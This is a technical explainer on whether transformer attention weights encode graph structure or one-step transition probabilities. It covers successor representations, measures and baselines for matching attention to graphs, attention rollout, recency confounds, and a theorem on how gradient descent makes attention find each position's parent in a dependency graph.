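# Do transformer attention weights reflect graph structure and one-step dynamics?

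## Attention weights, graphs and one-step dynamics

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (such as words, image patches or labels for the nodes of a graph) and repeatedly mixes information between positions in the sequence. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and large language models still use versions of it. The mixing follows a table of numbers called attention weights, with one row per position. The weights in each row are never negative and sum to one.

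A table of transition probabilities has the same form. For a system that moves at random between states, each row lists the chances of going from one state to every other state in a single step, and these also sum to one. Because of this resemblance, researchers often read attention as a graph showing which state follows which, or which variable depends on which. Whether trained attention encodes such a graph is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on which graph one means and which way its arrows point.

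### What a transformer computes

The network holds a vector at each position. An attention head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The query expresses what the position is looking up, the key is what other positions' queries match against, and the value is the material available for copying. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ)V

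where the rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key. The dot product of position i's query with each key gives one score per position. Dividing by √dₖ stops the scores from growing with the length of the vectors; Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores leave the softmax with almost no gradient to learn from. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the row's total, so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Call the resulting table A. Its entry Aᵢⱼ is the weight that position i gives to position j, and the head's result at i is the average of all the values under those weights.

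The softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to one, so even an untrained network with random parameters produces something that looks like a transition table. It also gives every finite score a weight above zero, whereas real transition tables often contain many exact zeros.

A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own A. The original model had eight heads per layer and six layers in each of its two halves. A feed-forward layer follows the heads. It applies two linear maps, with a simple nonlinearity between them, to each position separately, so it cannot bring in information from other positions.

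Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote this machinery to make it easier to analyze what a single head does. Every position has a residual stream, a running vector to which each head and each feed-forward layer adds its output. A head's contribution at position i is the sum over j of AᵢⱼxⱼM, where Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from i to j, xⱼ is the residual stream at j, and M is the value-output map, the product of the head's value and output matrices. A determines which positions the head reads from, while M separately determines what it copies, so a head can give a large weight to a position from which it copies almost nothing.

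In deep networks, the vector at position j no longer represents only token j after the first layer, because earlier heads have added information from other positions. Elhage and colleagues believe that part of the residual stream at each position is often devoted to information about other tokens. A late-layer attention weight on position j is therefore a weight on the information accumulated there, which may not be about node j.

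The last component is the causal mask. A model that generates text one token at a time must not use later tokens to predict earlier ones, so it sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. The original transformer used this mask in the decoder, which wrote the translation, but not in the encoder, which processed the source sentence and let every position attend to every other.

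### Graphs, transition matrices and longer walks

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges between them. In a directed graph each edge has an arrow. Take four nodes: node 1 has edges to nodes 2 and 3, both of these lead to node 4, and node 4 leads back to node 1. Nodes 2 and 3 are the successors of node 1, since one step reaches them. Node 4 is reachable from node 1 without being a successor, and its graph distance from node 1 is two, the number of edges on the shortest path. Going the other way along the arrows, nodes 2 and 3 are the parents of node 4. ("Parent" also has a wider use in this literature, for any earlier variable or position on which a later one directly depends.)

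The adjacency matrix has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. A reachability matrix does the same for pairs of nodes joined by a path of any length. The transition matrix P contains probabilities instead, where Pᵢⱼ is the chance that a walk now at node i is at node j one step later. If a walk at node 1 is equally likely to move to node 2 or node 3, row 1 of P has 0.5 for each of those nodes. P describes the one-step dynamics of the system, and its kth power, Pᵏ, gives the probabilities after k steps.

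One can also add the powers together and count later steps for less. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced this object to reinforcement learning as the successor representation. Despite the name it covers far more than successors in the one-step sense. Millidge (2025), in *Equivalence of Personalized PageRank and Successor Representations*, writes it as

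I + γP + γ²P² + … = (I − γP)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later steps lose importance. Row i then holds the expected number of discounted visits to each node by a walk that starts at i. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, a review of the subject, start the count at the first step instead, which gives P + γP² + γ²P³ and so on, and leaves out the trivial fact that the walk begins where it begins.

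Every row of either version sums to one when multiplied by 1 − γ. Because its entries are also non-negative, the scaled successor representation could describe attention weights just as P could. In *LiSA*, Dastani, Shakeri and colleagues (2026) interpret the normalised sum as a walker that decides after each step whether to continue or stop, with each row giving the probabilities of where it ends up. Millidge shows that the same mathematics underlies personalized PageRank, a variant of Google's page-ranking method in which a random surfer keeps jumping back to a chosen starting page.

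The table below lists the candidates for node 1 in the four-node graph. The last two rows use the version that starts at the first step, multiplied by 1 − γ and rounded.

| Row for node 1 | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacency matrix | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| P (one step) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| P² (two steps) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
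| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The discounted rows show that the successor representation need not fall with graph distance. Node 4 is twice as far away as node 2, yet it has the same value as node 2 at γ = 0.5 and nearly double at γ = 0.9, because every walk from node 1 passes through node 4 while only half pass through node 2. In Carvalho and colleagues' maze example, the values do fall with distance when the agent moves at random, from 5.97 for a state near the start to 0.16 for one further away. (These are visit counts before normalisation, so they can exceed one.) When the agent instead takes the shortest path to a goal in the same maze, the value of that distant state, which lies on the path, rises to 0.66, and the values of states off the path drop to zero.

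The discounted sum loses information about timing. A single row does not distinguish a visit at the first step from a visit at the third, and Carvalho and colleagues accordingly describe the representation as discarding information about individual transitions. An attention row that resembled it would summarize where the process tends to go, but would be a poor guide to what happens next.

Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025), in *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, leave out the data-generating process and treat A itself as the transition matrix in image models. One row of A gives one step of their chain, and powers of A trace indirect attention, where position i attends to j and j attends to k. They find that image patches with similar meaning attend to one another and form clusters in which the chain tends to stay, and that following the chain for several steps gives sharper outlines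 of objects than a single row does. This is useful for analysing a trained network, but the chain's states are tokens and its probabilities come from the network's own softmax, so nothing in the construction ties A to the transition matrix of any process outside the network. The network also never computes those powers, because a head applies its A only once. Dastani and colleagues had to design a new module to compute a sum over powers inside a layer.

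### Which way the weights point

*From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Aᵢⱼ as the weight with which position i takes in material from position j, so information travels from j to i. This is the opposite direction to a walker who follows row i of the attention table and moves from i to j. When a node attends to its successor, its vector gains information about a place the process could go next.

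Suppose first that each node has a position in the input and there is no mask. Attention can then follow the graph's edges forward or backward. With forward attention, node 1 could split its weight equally between nodes 2 and 3, as in P, and node 4 would put all its weight on node 1. With backward attention, node 4 would instead attend to its parents, nodes 2 and 3. A test that ignores edge direction cannot distinguish the two patterns.

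A model that predicts the next state from a history of states, however, cannot attend to that next state, because it has no position in the input yet. The model can only attend back to the next state's parent, the state it depends on. Suppose the fifth variable in a sequence depends on the second. The model predicts the fifth at position four, so the weight in row four of the attention matrix should fall on position two.

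If each state depends only on the one just before it, the next state's parent is already at the position that makes the prediction. One-step dynamics would then appear as a position attending to itself, or would not appear in attention at all. Elhage and colleagues analyse a transformer with zero layers, which turns the current token into a vector and the vector directly into a prediction. At best, such a model learns how often each token follows each other token, which amounts to storing a transition matrix without using attention.

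A predicting model can attend to a successor only by finding an earlier copy of it. If the process has visited node 2 before, node 2 has a position in the history. In *From Self-Attention to Markov Models*, Ildiz, Huang and colleagues (2024) study a model that works entirely this way. It has one layer and one head, its values are the token vectors, and it picks each next token with probability proportional to the total attention on that token's copies. They prove that the total weight on the copies of token j is mⱼPᵢⱼ / Σₖ mₖPᵢₖ, where i is the current token and mⱼ is token j's share of the prompt.

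The factor mⱼ has large effects. Suppose token 1 is followed by tokens 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the prompt is 1, 2, 1. Token 3 is the most likely continuation, but it gets no weight because it is absent from the prompt. Token 1 gets 0.57 and token 2 gets 0.43. Ildiz and colleagues also prove that, for any transition matrix without zero entries, some setting of the attention parameters matches it in this way. So attention can encode transition probabilities exactly in a model built for the purpose, but even there the observed weights are the probabilities distorted by the contents of the prompt.

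### Graphs in the prompt and graphs in the parameters

In some experiments the graph is part of the input. The prompt lists the edges, or supplies one token per node, and the graph may change from one prompt to the next. The network then has to combine facts from different positions. Attention is the only component that moves information between positions, so it is the natural place to look for the graph. A node's successor may appear before it in a list of edges, so a model with a causal mask can attend backward in the text while attending forward in the graph.

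In other experiments the graph is fixed, and the network learns it during training from many sequences generated from the graph. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) trains transformers on paths through a directed graph, each preceded by its start and target nodes. At test time the prompt contains only the start and the target, and the model must write out a valid path. Most of the possible next nodes do not appear in the prompt, so the model cannot attend to them. For their mathematical analysis, Wang and colleagues fix all the attention on the target token, a simplification that their experiments support. The model then learns which node leads to which in other parameters, so its attention weights alone would not show the edges it uses.

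### Four claims about attention

Statements that attention "reflects" a graph usually amount to one of these:

1. Attention favours neighbours. A row places more weight on successors, or on parents, than on other nodes.
2. Attention falls with graph distance. Nodes two steps away get less than nodes one step away, nodes three steps away less again, and so on.
3. Attention equals the transition probabilities. The weights match P number by number.
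4. Attention shows causes. A high weight identifies something that makes a difference.

The claims grow more ambitious down the list, and each needs its own numerical test because evidence for one is not evidence for the next. A row that gives node 2 a weight of 0.7 and node 3 a weight of 0.2 favours the successors of node 1 but does not match the coin-toss probabilities. On a larger graph, a head could place 80% of its weight on successors and still give nodes five steps away more weight than nodes two steps away. Evidence for the second claim can even count against the third. A row of P is zero for every node that is not a successor, so a smooth decline over two, three and four steps is evidence against equality with P and looks more like a discounted sum.

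The fourth claim differs in kind from the others and covers two separate ideas. The first is causation in the data, where changing one variable would alter another in the process that generated the sequence. Transition probabilities do not establish this. A falling barometer often precedes a storm, so a head that matched those probabilities perfectly would give the barometer a high weight, even though forcing the needle down does not bring rain. The second idea is influence in the model, meaning how much the output changes when one changes an input or an internal quantity. The attention weight alone does not measure this influence, because the value-output map also determines what a head passes on, so researchers measure it by intervening on the network. Ablation removes a component or replaces its output with an average. Patching replaces an internal activation with one recorded on a different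 input. Both are experiments on the network, so if ablating a head that attends to the barometer ruins the forecast, this shows that the forecast depended on that head, but not what caused the storm.

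## How to measure whether attention matches a graph

Testing any of these four claims requires turning a network's attention into a table with one row and one column per node, then comparing that table with the graph. Most steps involve a choice, and some choices can create a match or hide one.

### From tokens to nodes

A prompt rarely has exactly one token per node. A tokenizer may split a node's name into pieces, and a node with three edges appears three times in a list of edges. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) deals with split words in BERT, a text model without a causal mask, whose tokenizer split about 8% of the words in the data. The paper sums the attention going to a word's pieces and averages the attention coming from them, so the attention from each word still sums to one.

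The same rule works for repeated mentions of a node, but a node with three mentions then collects three times as much weight as a node with one, even if the head spreads its attention evenly over the tokens. Any baseline therefore has to be merged the same way. Averaging the rows also assumes that all mentions of a node behave alike. This is doubtful in a list of edges, where B may be the end of one edge and the start of another.

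Some tokens don't represent any node. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token that marks the end of each text. Uniform attention would give this token about 1/64, since it occurs twice in a 128-token segment. They estimated from gradients that changing the attention to the separator would barely affect BERT's output, so they interpreted it as a "no-op" that a head uses when its function does not apply.

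Researchers usually leave such tokens out. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026), for example, counts only attention on the tokens that make up edges in its backtracking ratio. If a head puts 0.90 of its attention on the separator, 0.06 on successors and 0.04 on other nodes, then successors get 6% of its total attention but 60% of its attention to nodes. Readers need both figures to know what the head is doing.

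Measuring the match also requires choosing which heads to use. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads produces 144 attention tables for each input. Averaging them all is simple, but it dilutes a single head that follows the edges closely. The best number of heads to average seems to depend on the model. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, ranked the heads of several protein models by how well they picked out amino acids that touch in the folded protein. In some models one head dominated, and averaging more than about three heads made the match worse. In others, different heads did best on different proteins, and averaging seven to ten heads worked better.

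### Measures of match

The natural measure for the first claim, that attention favours neighbours, is successor mass, the total weight that a node's row places on its successors:

Sᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ, where j runs over the successors of node i

It lies between 0 and 1, and averaging it over all nodes gives one number per head. For backward attention, the sum is over parents instead.

*BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani et al., 2020) applies a similar measure to protein models. Its graph joins amino acids that lie within 8 angstroms of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the chain. One version of the measure divides the total attention on joined pairs by the total attention on all pairs. For its main results, the paper computes the share of attention weights above 0.3 that fall on joined pairs. The best head reached 63.2%, although only 1.3% of all pairs are joined.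 Because of the threshold, this share describes only a head's largest weights, so a head can score well even if it spreads its attention thinly in most rows.

Testing the second claim means grouping pairs of nodes by graph distance and averaging the attention weight per pair in each group. The total weight can rise with distance even as the average falls, because many graphs have more nodes at distance three than at distance one.

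AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen edge has a higher attention weight than a randomly chosen non-edge, with ties counting as half. Random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On sparse graphs, AUROC can be high even when the highest weights are not on edges. For example, if 100 of 10,000 pairs are edges and every edge outranks exactly 95% of the non-edges, the AUROC is 0.95, but 495 non-edges rank above all the edges, so none of the 100 highest weights belongs to an edge. Thorstenson avoids this problem by reporting what share of the highest-scoring pairs are real contacts. El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, set a threshold that keeps about as many pairs as the graph has edges, and then score the overlap between the kept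 pairs and the edges.

None of these measures uses the transition probabilities. Spearman's rank correlation with P tests whether likelier transitions get larger weights, but not whether the weights differ by the right amounts. If P gives three successors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, attention of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 has a perfect rank correlation. Testing the third claim, that attention equals P, requires a measure that compares the values themselves, such as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two rows. In this example it is 0.3, so 30% of the attention weight would have to move to match P.

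### A worked example

In the four-node graph from before, now labeled with letters instead of numbers, A leads to B and C, B and C each lead to D, and D leads back to A.

Now suppose a head's weights equal the normalised discounted sum with a factor of 1/2, starting at the first step. Steps 1, 2, 3, … then have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …. A walk from A is at B or C after steps 1, 4, 7 and every third step from there, so B and C share 1/2 + 1/16 + 1/128 + … = 4/7. Similarly, D gets 2/7 and A gets 1/7. The row for A therefore has 2/7 on each of B, C and D, and 1/7 on A.

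Its successor mass is 4/7, compared with 1 for the one-step row and 1/2 for uniform attention over all four nodes. The small advantage over uniform attention comes entirely from A's low weight on itself. Removing that weight and rescaling the row leaves B, C and D with 1/3 each, so the successor mass is 2/3, the same as for uniform attention over those three nodes.

The other rows look rather different:

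| Row | Successor mass | Same under uniform attention | Weight per node at distance 1 | At distance 2 | At distance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/7 | 1/2 | 2/7 | 2/7 | none |
| B | 4/7 | 1/4 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/14 |
| C | 4/7 | 1/4 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/14 |
| D | 4/7 | 1/4 | 4/7 | 1/7 | none |

The same successor mass is close to chance for row A but more than twice chance for the other rows, so each row needs its own baseline. Pooling the rows also hides a tie in row A. The average weight over all pairs appears to decline steadily, from 0.46 at distance 1 to 0.23 at distance 2 and 0.07 at distance 3. The AUROC over all pairs of different nodes is 0.91, but it is 0.5 within row A because the non-successor D gets the same weight as both successors.

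For row A, the rank correlation with P is 0.58 if A's weight on itself is included. Without it, the correlation is undefined because the remaining weights are all equal. The total variation distance from P is 3/7. So this head gives successors more weight overall, and its average weight falls with distance, but its weights are far from the transition probabilities.

### Attention rollout

Everything so far treats each layer separately, although later layers attend to mixtures of earlier tokens. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout as a way to trace these mixtures back to the input tokens. They average the heads in each layer to get one table per layer, A₁ to A_L, and compute

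R = ½(I + A_L) × … × ½(I + A₂) × ½(I + A₁)

The identity matrix I represents the residual stream, and the factors of ½ keep each row's sum at one. With two layers, the product expands to ¼(I + A₁ + A₂ + A₂A₁). *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) describes the same calculation as a sum over paths from an input token to a later position, where each path contributes the product of the weights along it.

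Rollout assumes that information from different tokens mixes linearly, in proportion to the attention weights. It also gives the residual stream and the attention heads equal shares in every layer, and leaves out the value-output maps and feed-forward layers. How much harm these assumptions do varies by model. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer model to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural, and measured each word's importance by blanking it out. In the last layer, these importance scores had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention and 0.71 with rollout. For a pretrained model that classified the sentiment of sentences, they measured importance with gradients, and the last-layer correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

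Rollout is also a poor test of one-step structure. Suppose two successive layers both have attention exactly equal to P on the four-node graph. Rollout gives ¼(I + 2P + P²), which spreads A's attention uniformly, with 1/4 on every node. El and colleagues multiply layers without adding the identity, which in this case would give P², with all of A's weight on D and a successor mass of zero. These calculations describe how far information could travel, so it makes sense to report them alongside the individual layers, not in place of them.

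With a causal mask, rollout also favours early tokens because they are visible to more positions, as Abnar and Zuidema pointed out. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that each token's context converges exponentially towards the first token as layers are added. If that first token happens to name a successor, rollout will show a match unrelated to the graph. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) reports that its own version of rollout, averaged over a corpus, agrees much better with gradients and blank-out scores than versions with a fixed residual share do.

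*Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (Bao, Lai and Gilpin, 2026) used attention rollout to estimate how many dimensions the model needed to represent a physical system. The estimate was the stable rank of the rollout table, which is roughly its number of independent directions. The paper recovered the system's transition matrix by sampling the model's predictions, not from the attention weights.

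### Baselines and controls

The minimum baseline is the total weight that uniform attention would put on a node's successors. For a node with two successors among 100 visible nodes, this is 0.02. In a model with a causal mask, the baseline should be computed over only the unmasked positions in each row, so it differs at every position.

An untrained model with the same architecture and inputs shows how much of the match arises without training. Clark and colleagues used a stricter version that kept BERT's pretrained word and position vectors and randomised all the other parameters. Vig and colleagues tried a randomly initialised model and one trained on shuffled sequences, but neither produced attention weights above their threshold of 0.3, which left nothing to compare. They instead shuffled the attention weights within each row of the trained model's attention matrices, which preserves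 how sharply a head focuses but removes information about where it focuses.

A related control is to shuffle the graph's node labels at random many times, keeping the attention table fixed, and recompute the match after each shuffle. If the real labels do not match better than the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that attention follows these particular edges.

Nodes with many incoming edges can still produce a false match. If every other node in a graph has an edge to one hub, a head that always attends to the hub has a successor mass of 1 on every row except the hub's, even though it does not distinguish one node's successors from another's. Shuffling the labels does not expose this, because it usually gives the hub's edges to another node, and the false match then collapses as a real match would. Comparing each successor with a non-successor that has the same number of incoming edges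 addresses the problem. Thorstenson's correction serves a similar purpose by subtracting the background level of each row and column, so that a position cannot score well just by attracting attention from everywhere.

*Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization* (2017) shows that the frequency of a node in a long random walk on an undirected graph is proportional to its degree. A head that attends more to frequent tokens will therefore attend more to high-degree nodes.

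### Why recency looks like graph distance

When the input is a walk through the graph, the order of the tokens already contains information about distances in the graph. The previous token is always one step away, the token before that is at most two steps away, and a node at distance five cannot have appeared in the last four steps.

Consider a head whose weights depend only on position. It puts a share wₖ of its attention on the token k steps back, whatever that token is. On an undirected graph, a long random walk looks the same forwards and backwards, so the average weight from node i to node j is

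w₁Pᵢⱼ + w₂(P²)ᵢⱼ + w₃(P³)ᵢⱼ + …

If the weights halve with each step back, this is exactly the normalised discounted sum, so the head reproduces the successor representation without using any node's identity.

The same mathematics appears in work on node embeddings, which represent nodes as vectors learned from random walks. *Comprehend DeepWalk as Matrix Factorization* (2015) shows that counting which nodes follow each other within a window of t steps gives the average of P, P², …, Pᵗ. *Watch Your Step* (2017) gives the corresponding sum when a pair k steps apart counts for 1/k.

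The effect can be large. Suppose a walker moves left or right with equal probability around a ring of 100 nodes, and a head puts 1/2 of its weight on the previous token, 1/4 on the one before, and so on. On average, each node at distance 1 gets about 0.31 of the weight, each node at distance 2 gets 0.08, and each node at distance 3 gets 0.02. The successor mass is 0.62, about thirty times the uniform value. On a directed graph, the head would put more weight on the current node's parents instead, because the previous token is always one of them.

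If a head matches the graph only because it prefers recent tokens, comparing it with uniform attention, an untrained model or shuffled labels would still make the match look genuine, because these baselines may not share that preference. Training could plausibly produce such a head. *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (2025) proves that, in a transformer trained on random walks, the attention score of the immediately preceding position outgrows the scores of the other positions.

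Matching token positions separates the effect of graph structure from that of recency. On the ring, the token three steps back is sometimes a neighbour of the current node and sometimes three edges away. Attention to that token should differ between these cases if it follows the graph, but will not if it follows recency alone.

Clark and colleagues applied the same idea to grammar by comparing each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed offset. One head found the verb for 86.8% of direct objects, against 40.0% for the best offset, a gap that is hard to explain by position. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head scored 70.4% and the offset rule 70.2%. Researchers can also remove positional cues when they build the data. Xu and colleagues renumber the nodes at random and shuffle the edges in every prompt, so position in the list gives no clue to the route.

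### Choosing the best head

If none of a model's 144 heads is related to the graph, about seven will still pass a 5% significance test by chance. Picking the best head and testing it as if it were the only candidate therefore makes a false match almost certain. Trying different layers, thresholds and edge directions multiplies the number of tests.

Vig and colleagues report the highest-scoring heads, so they use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of heads. This protects against finding a match where none exists, but the top score will still tend to overestimate how well that head matches, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually high partly by chance.

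A cleaner method is to choose the heads on one set of graphs and report their scores on another. Thorstenson picked ten heads of a protein model using ten labelled proteins and tested their average on 29 different ones, all filtered to exclude close relatives of the model's likely training data. Real contacts made up 45.9% of the highest-scoring pairs. Heads chosen and tested the same way on an older benchmark, which probably overlapped with the training data, scored at least 30 percentage points higher. Thorstenson treats that gap as an upper limit on the effect of the overlap, because the newer proteins may also be harder. A graph experiment can do the same by fixing the head, layer and edge direction first, then testing them on graphs that neither the model nor the researcher has seen.

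## How training puts a dependency graph into attention

If each token in the data depends on the one before it, a head that always attends to the previous token has learned that dependency. In other data, a token may depend on one elsewhere in the sequence, and training has to locate it. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* that gradient descent can do this in a simplified transformer that isn't given the dependencies directly. After training, nearly all of each position's attention goes to its parent, the token it depends on.

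### The task

Each position in a sequence has at most one parent, which always comes earlier. These links form a hidden graph that is the same for all sequences. To generate each one, the process draws a new transition matrix over a small alphabet of tokens and then fills in the positions in order. If a position has a parent, its token is sampled from the matrix row for the parent's token. A root, which has no parent, gets a token sampled from the long-run frequencies of the Markov chain that the matrix defines. The final token is chosen uniformly at random, and the model has to predict what would follow it under the same matrix.

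In the paper's illustration, position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of 4, and position 3 is the parent of 5. If instead every position depends on the one just before it, the sequence is an ordinary Markov chain. If each even position depends on the odd position before it, the sequence is a list of input-output pairs, and the task is to infer the function that connects them.

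The transition probabilities are new in every sequence, so memorising them would not help. The model has to estimate them by counting which token followed which, and it can only count correctly if it pairs the right positions. Only the graph stays the same across sequences, so it is the part worth storing in the parameters.

### What the two layers do

Nichani and colleagues describe a two-layer solution. In the first layer, each position attends to its parent and copies the parent's token into its own residual stream. In the second layer, the final position attends equally to every position whose parent has the same token as the final position. The average of the tokens at those positions is the prediction:

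π̂(s′ | s) = (number of edges from a token s to a token s′) / (number of edges from a token s)

For a Markov chain, this is an induction head, a circuit that finds earlier copies of the current token and attends to the tokens that followed them.

In the four-node graph used earlier, A leads to B or C, both lead to D, and D leads back to A. If the prompt is the walk D A B D A C D A B D A, the final A attends in the second layer to the three tokens that came after earlier A's, which are B, C and B. B therefore gets 2/3 of the weight and C gets 1/3, while the true probabilities are 1/2 each. Adding up the second-layer weights by state gives an estimate of A's row of the transition matrix, based on the prompt. The first-layer weights give no such estimate, because they would be the same for any transition matrix.

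To prove that training finds this solution, Nichani and colleagues simplify the model. They keep only two trainable tables, one with a score for each pair of positions in the first layer and one with a score for each pair of tokens in the second. They fix everything else in advance, including what each head copies. The position scores start at zero, so attention starts out uniform. The token scores start with a slight preference for matching tokens. Gradient descent first trains only the position scores, then only the token scores, using the average loss over all possible sequences.

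According to the theorem, if the sequence is long enough, every position that has a parent puts an attention weight of at least 1 − O(1/T) on that parent, where T is the sequence length, and the prediction loss is close to the lowest possible value. The required length depends on the shape of the graph, because a tree with many branches provides fewer nearly independent examples of the transition matrix than a single chain of the same length. The trained model can also handle transition matrices very different from those in training, as long as none of their probabilities is too close to zero.

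### Why the parent wins

The proof relies on chi-squared mutual information, which measures how far two tokens are from being independent:

I(X; Y) = Σ (P(x, y) − P(x)P(y))² / (P(x)P(y))

The sum runs over all pairs of values, and it is zero when the tokens are independent.

At the start of training, the gradient pushes up the score from position i to position j in proportion to a quantity gᵢⱼ, compared with the average of that quantity over the row. Up to a small error, it is

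gᵢⱼ = E[ Σ (π(s′ | s) / μ(s′)) · P(sⱼ = s, sᵢ = s′) ] − 1

Here π is the transition matrix, μ gives the long-run frequency of each token, and the expectation is over the matrices in the training data. The ratio π(s′ | s) / μ(s′) is above one when s makes s′ more likely than usual. So gᵢⱼ is large when the tokens at positions j and i tend to form the same pairs as a token and its successor.

If j is the parent of i, this expression equals the chi-squared information between them. For any other earlier position j, it is at most the average of the information that the parent and j each carry about i.

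By the data processing inequality, if X is connected to Z only through Y, X cannot contain more information about Z than Y does. When each position has at most one parent, every other earlier position is connected to i only through i's parent. In the illustration, for instance, position 4 is connected to position 5 through positions 2, 1 and 3. The parent therefore contains at least as much information about i as any other earlier position does, and strictly more under the theorem's assumptions. As a result, the parent's score grows fastest until the parent has almost all the weight. A root is independent of everything before it, so its gradient is close to zero and its attention stays roughly uniform.

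Nichani and colleagues point out that this resembles the Chow–Liu algorithm from 1968, which fits a tree to data by linking the variables that share the most information. That algorithm has to compute explicitly how much information each pair of variables shares, whereas here these quantities appear in the gradient of an ordinary prediction loss.

### A two-state example

In a two-token Markov chain that switches tokens with probability 0.1 at each step, neighbouring tokens agree 90% of the time. The four possible pairs therefore have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, whereas each would have probability 0.25 if the tokens were independent. The chi-squared information between neighbours is 4 × 0.2² / 0.25 = 0.64. It falls to 0.41 for tokens two steps apart, which agree 82% of the time, and to 0.26 for tokens three steps apart, which agree 75.6% of the time.

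The gradient falls more slowly with lag. The ratio π/μ is 1.8 for tokens that agree and 0.2 for tokens that differ, so the entry is 1.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.18 − 1 = 0.51 for lag 2 and 0.41 for lag 3. After a few training steps, attention to earlier positions would therefore decline with distance, although only the previous token matters for prediction. Further training would remove this slope as the weight concentrates on one position, so a smooth decline can be a sign that training stopped early.

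However, a position can also attend to itself. A token always agrees with itself, so its entry is 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, which is higher than the parent's. The theorem rules this case out by requiring the transition matrices to be uniform on average, which excludes training on this one chain alone. The requirement is met if half of the sequences switch with probability 0.1 and the other half with probability 0.9.

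| | Itself | Lag 1 (parent) | Lag 2 | Lag 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared information, either chain | 1 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Gradient entry, all sequences switch with probability 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Gradient entry, half switch with 0.1 and half with 0.9 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.41 |

With the mixture, the parent still has the largest gradient entry, as the theorem guarantees, but the entries no longer decline steadily with lag. The entry at lag 3 is larger than the one at lag 2 because the two types of sequence cancel out at even lags. The data processing inequality determines which position has the largest entry, but not the order of the rest.

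"Distance" in this argument means distance in the dependency graph, regardless of sequence order. In the paper's five-position illustration, position 4 is next to position 5 in the sequence but four edges away in the graph, ignoring edge direction. If the two-state chain runs on this graph, position 4's chi-squared information about position 5 is only 0.17, compared with 0.41 for position 1, so a head trained this way does not simply favour recent tokens.

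### What happens in less simplified models

Nichani and colleagues also trained two-layer attention-only models without fixing most of the parameters or training the layers separately. These models still kept each head's output in its own part of the residual stream, which makes the parameters easier to interpret. With 10 tokens and 20 positions, the table of position scores converged to the adjacency matrix of the hidden graph, and nearly all the unneeded parameters stayed small.

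The experiment used 20 random graphs, each with 20 positions and a three-token alphabet. Each position had a 50% chance of being a root, and otherwise its parent was a random earlier position. The average attention weight on the parent was 0.837, with a standard deviation of 0.054 across graphs. Uniform attention would give about 0.14. The match is strong, though the weight is not as close to 1 as the theorem guarantees for very long sequences.

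A more standard transformer with feed-forward layers showed a similar pattern, except at positions with no parent. On a random graph, these positions seemed to attend to the first token, whereas the theorem predicts uniform attention. Reading that model's attention as a graph would therefore give edges to position 1 that do not exist in the data.

The theorem covers only graphs with one parent per position. When a position has several parents, pairwise information can fail to reveal a dependency. For example, if two parents are independent fair coin tosses and a token indicates whether they match, neither parent alone gives any information about the token, but together they determine it.

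For k parents, Nichani and colleagues constructed a model with k heads in the first layer, each copying one parent. The second layer finds positions where all k parents match. In their experiments with two or three parents, each trained head learned a different parent. Training had to start from small random parameters, because heads that started identical would receive identical gradients and stay identical. In such a model, no single head shows the whole graph, and averaging k perfect heads gives each parent a weight of only 1/k.

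Earlier work left the training of several heads as an open problem. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, prove a result for this problem using a different training objective. They associate each head with a different parent relationship and train a one-layer model to maximise a form of mutual information. Gradient ascent then reaches the best solution in polynomial time, and for one version of the objective the attention scores reflect the graph's adjacency matrix. This shows that several heads can learn several parents, but not that they would reliably do so under ordinary next-token training.

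### Positions are not states

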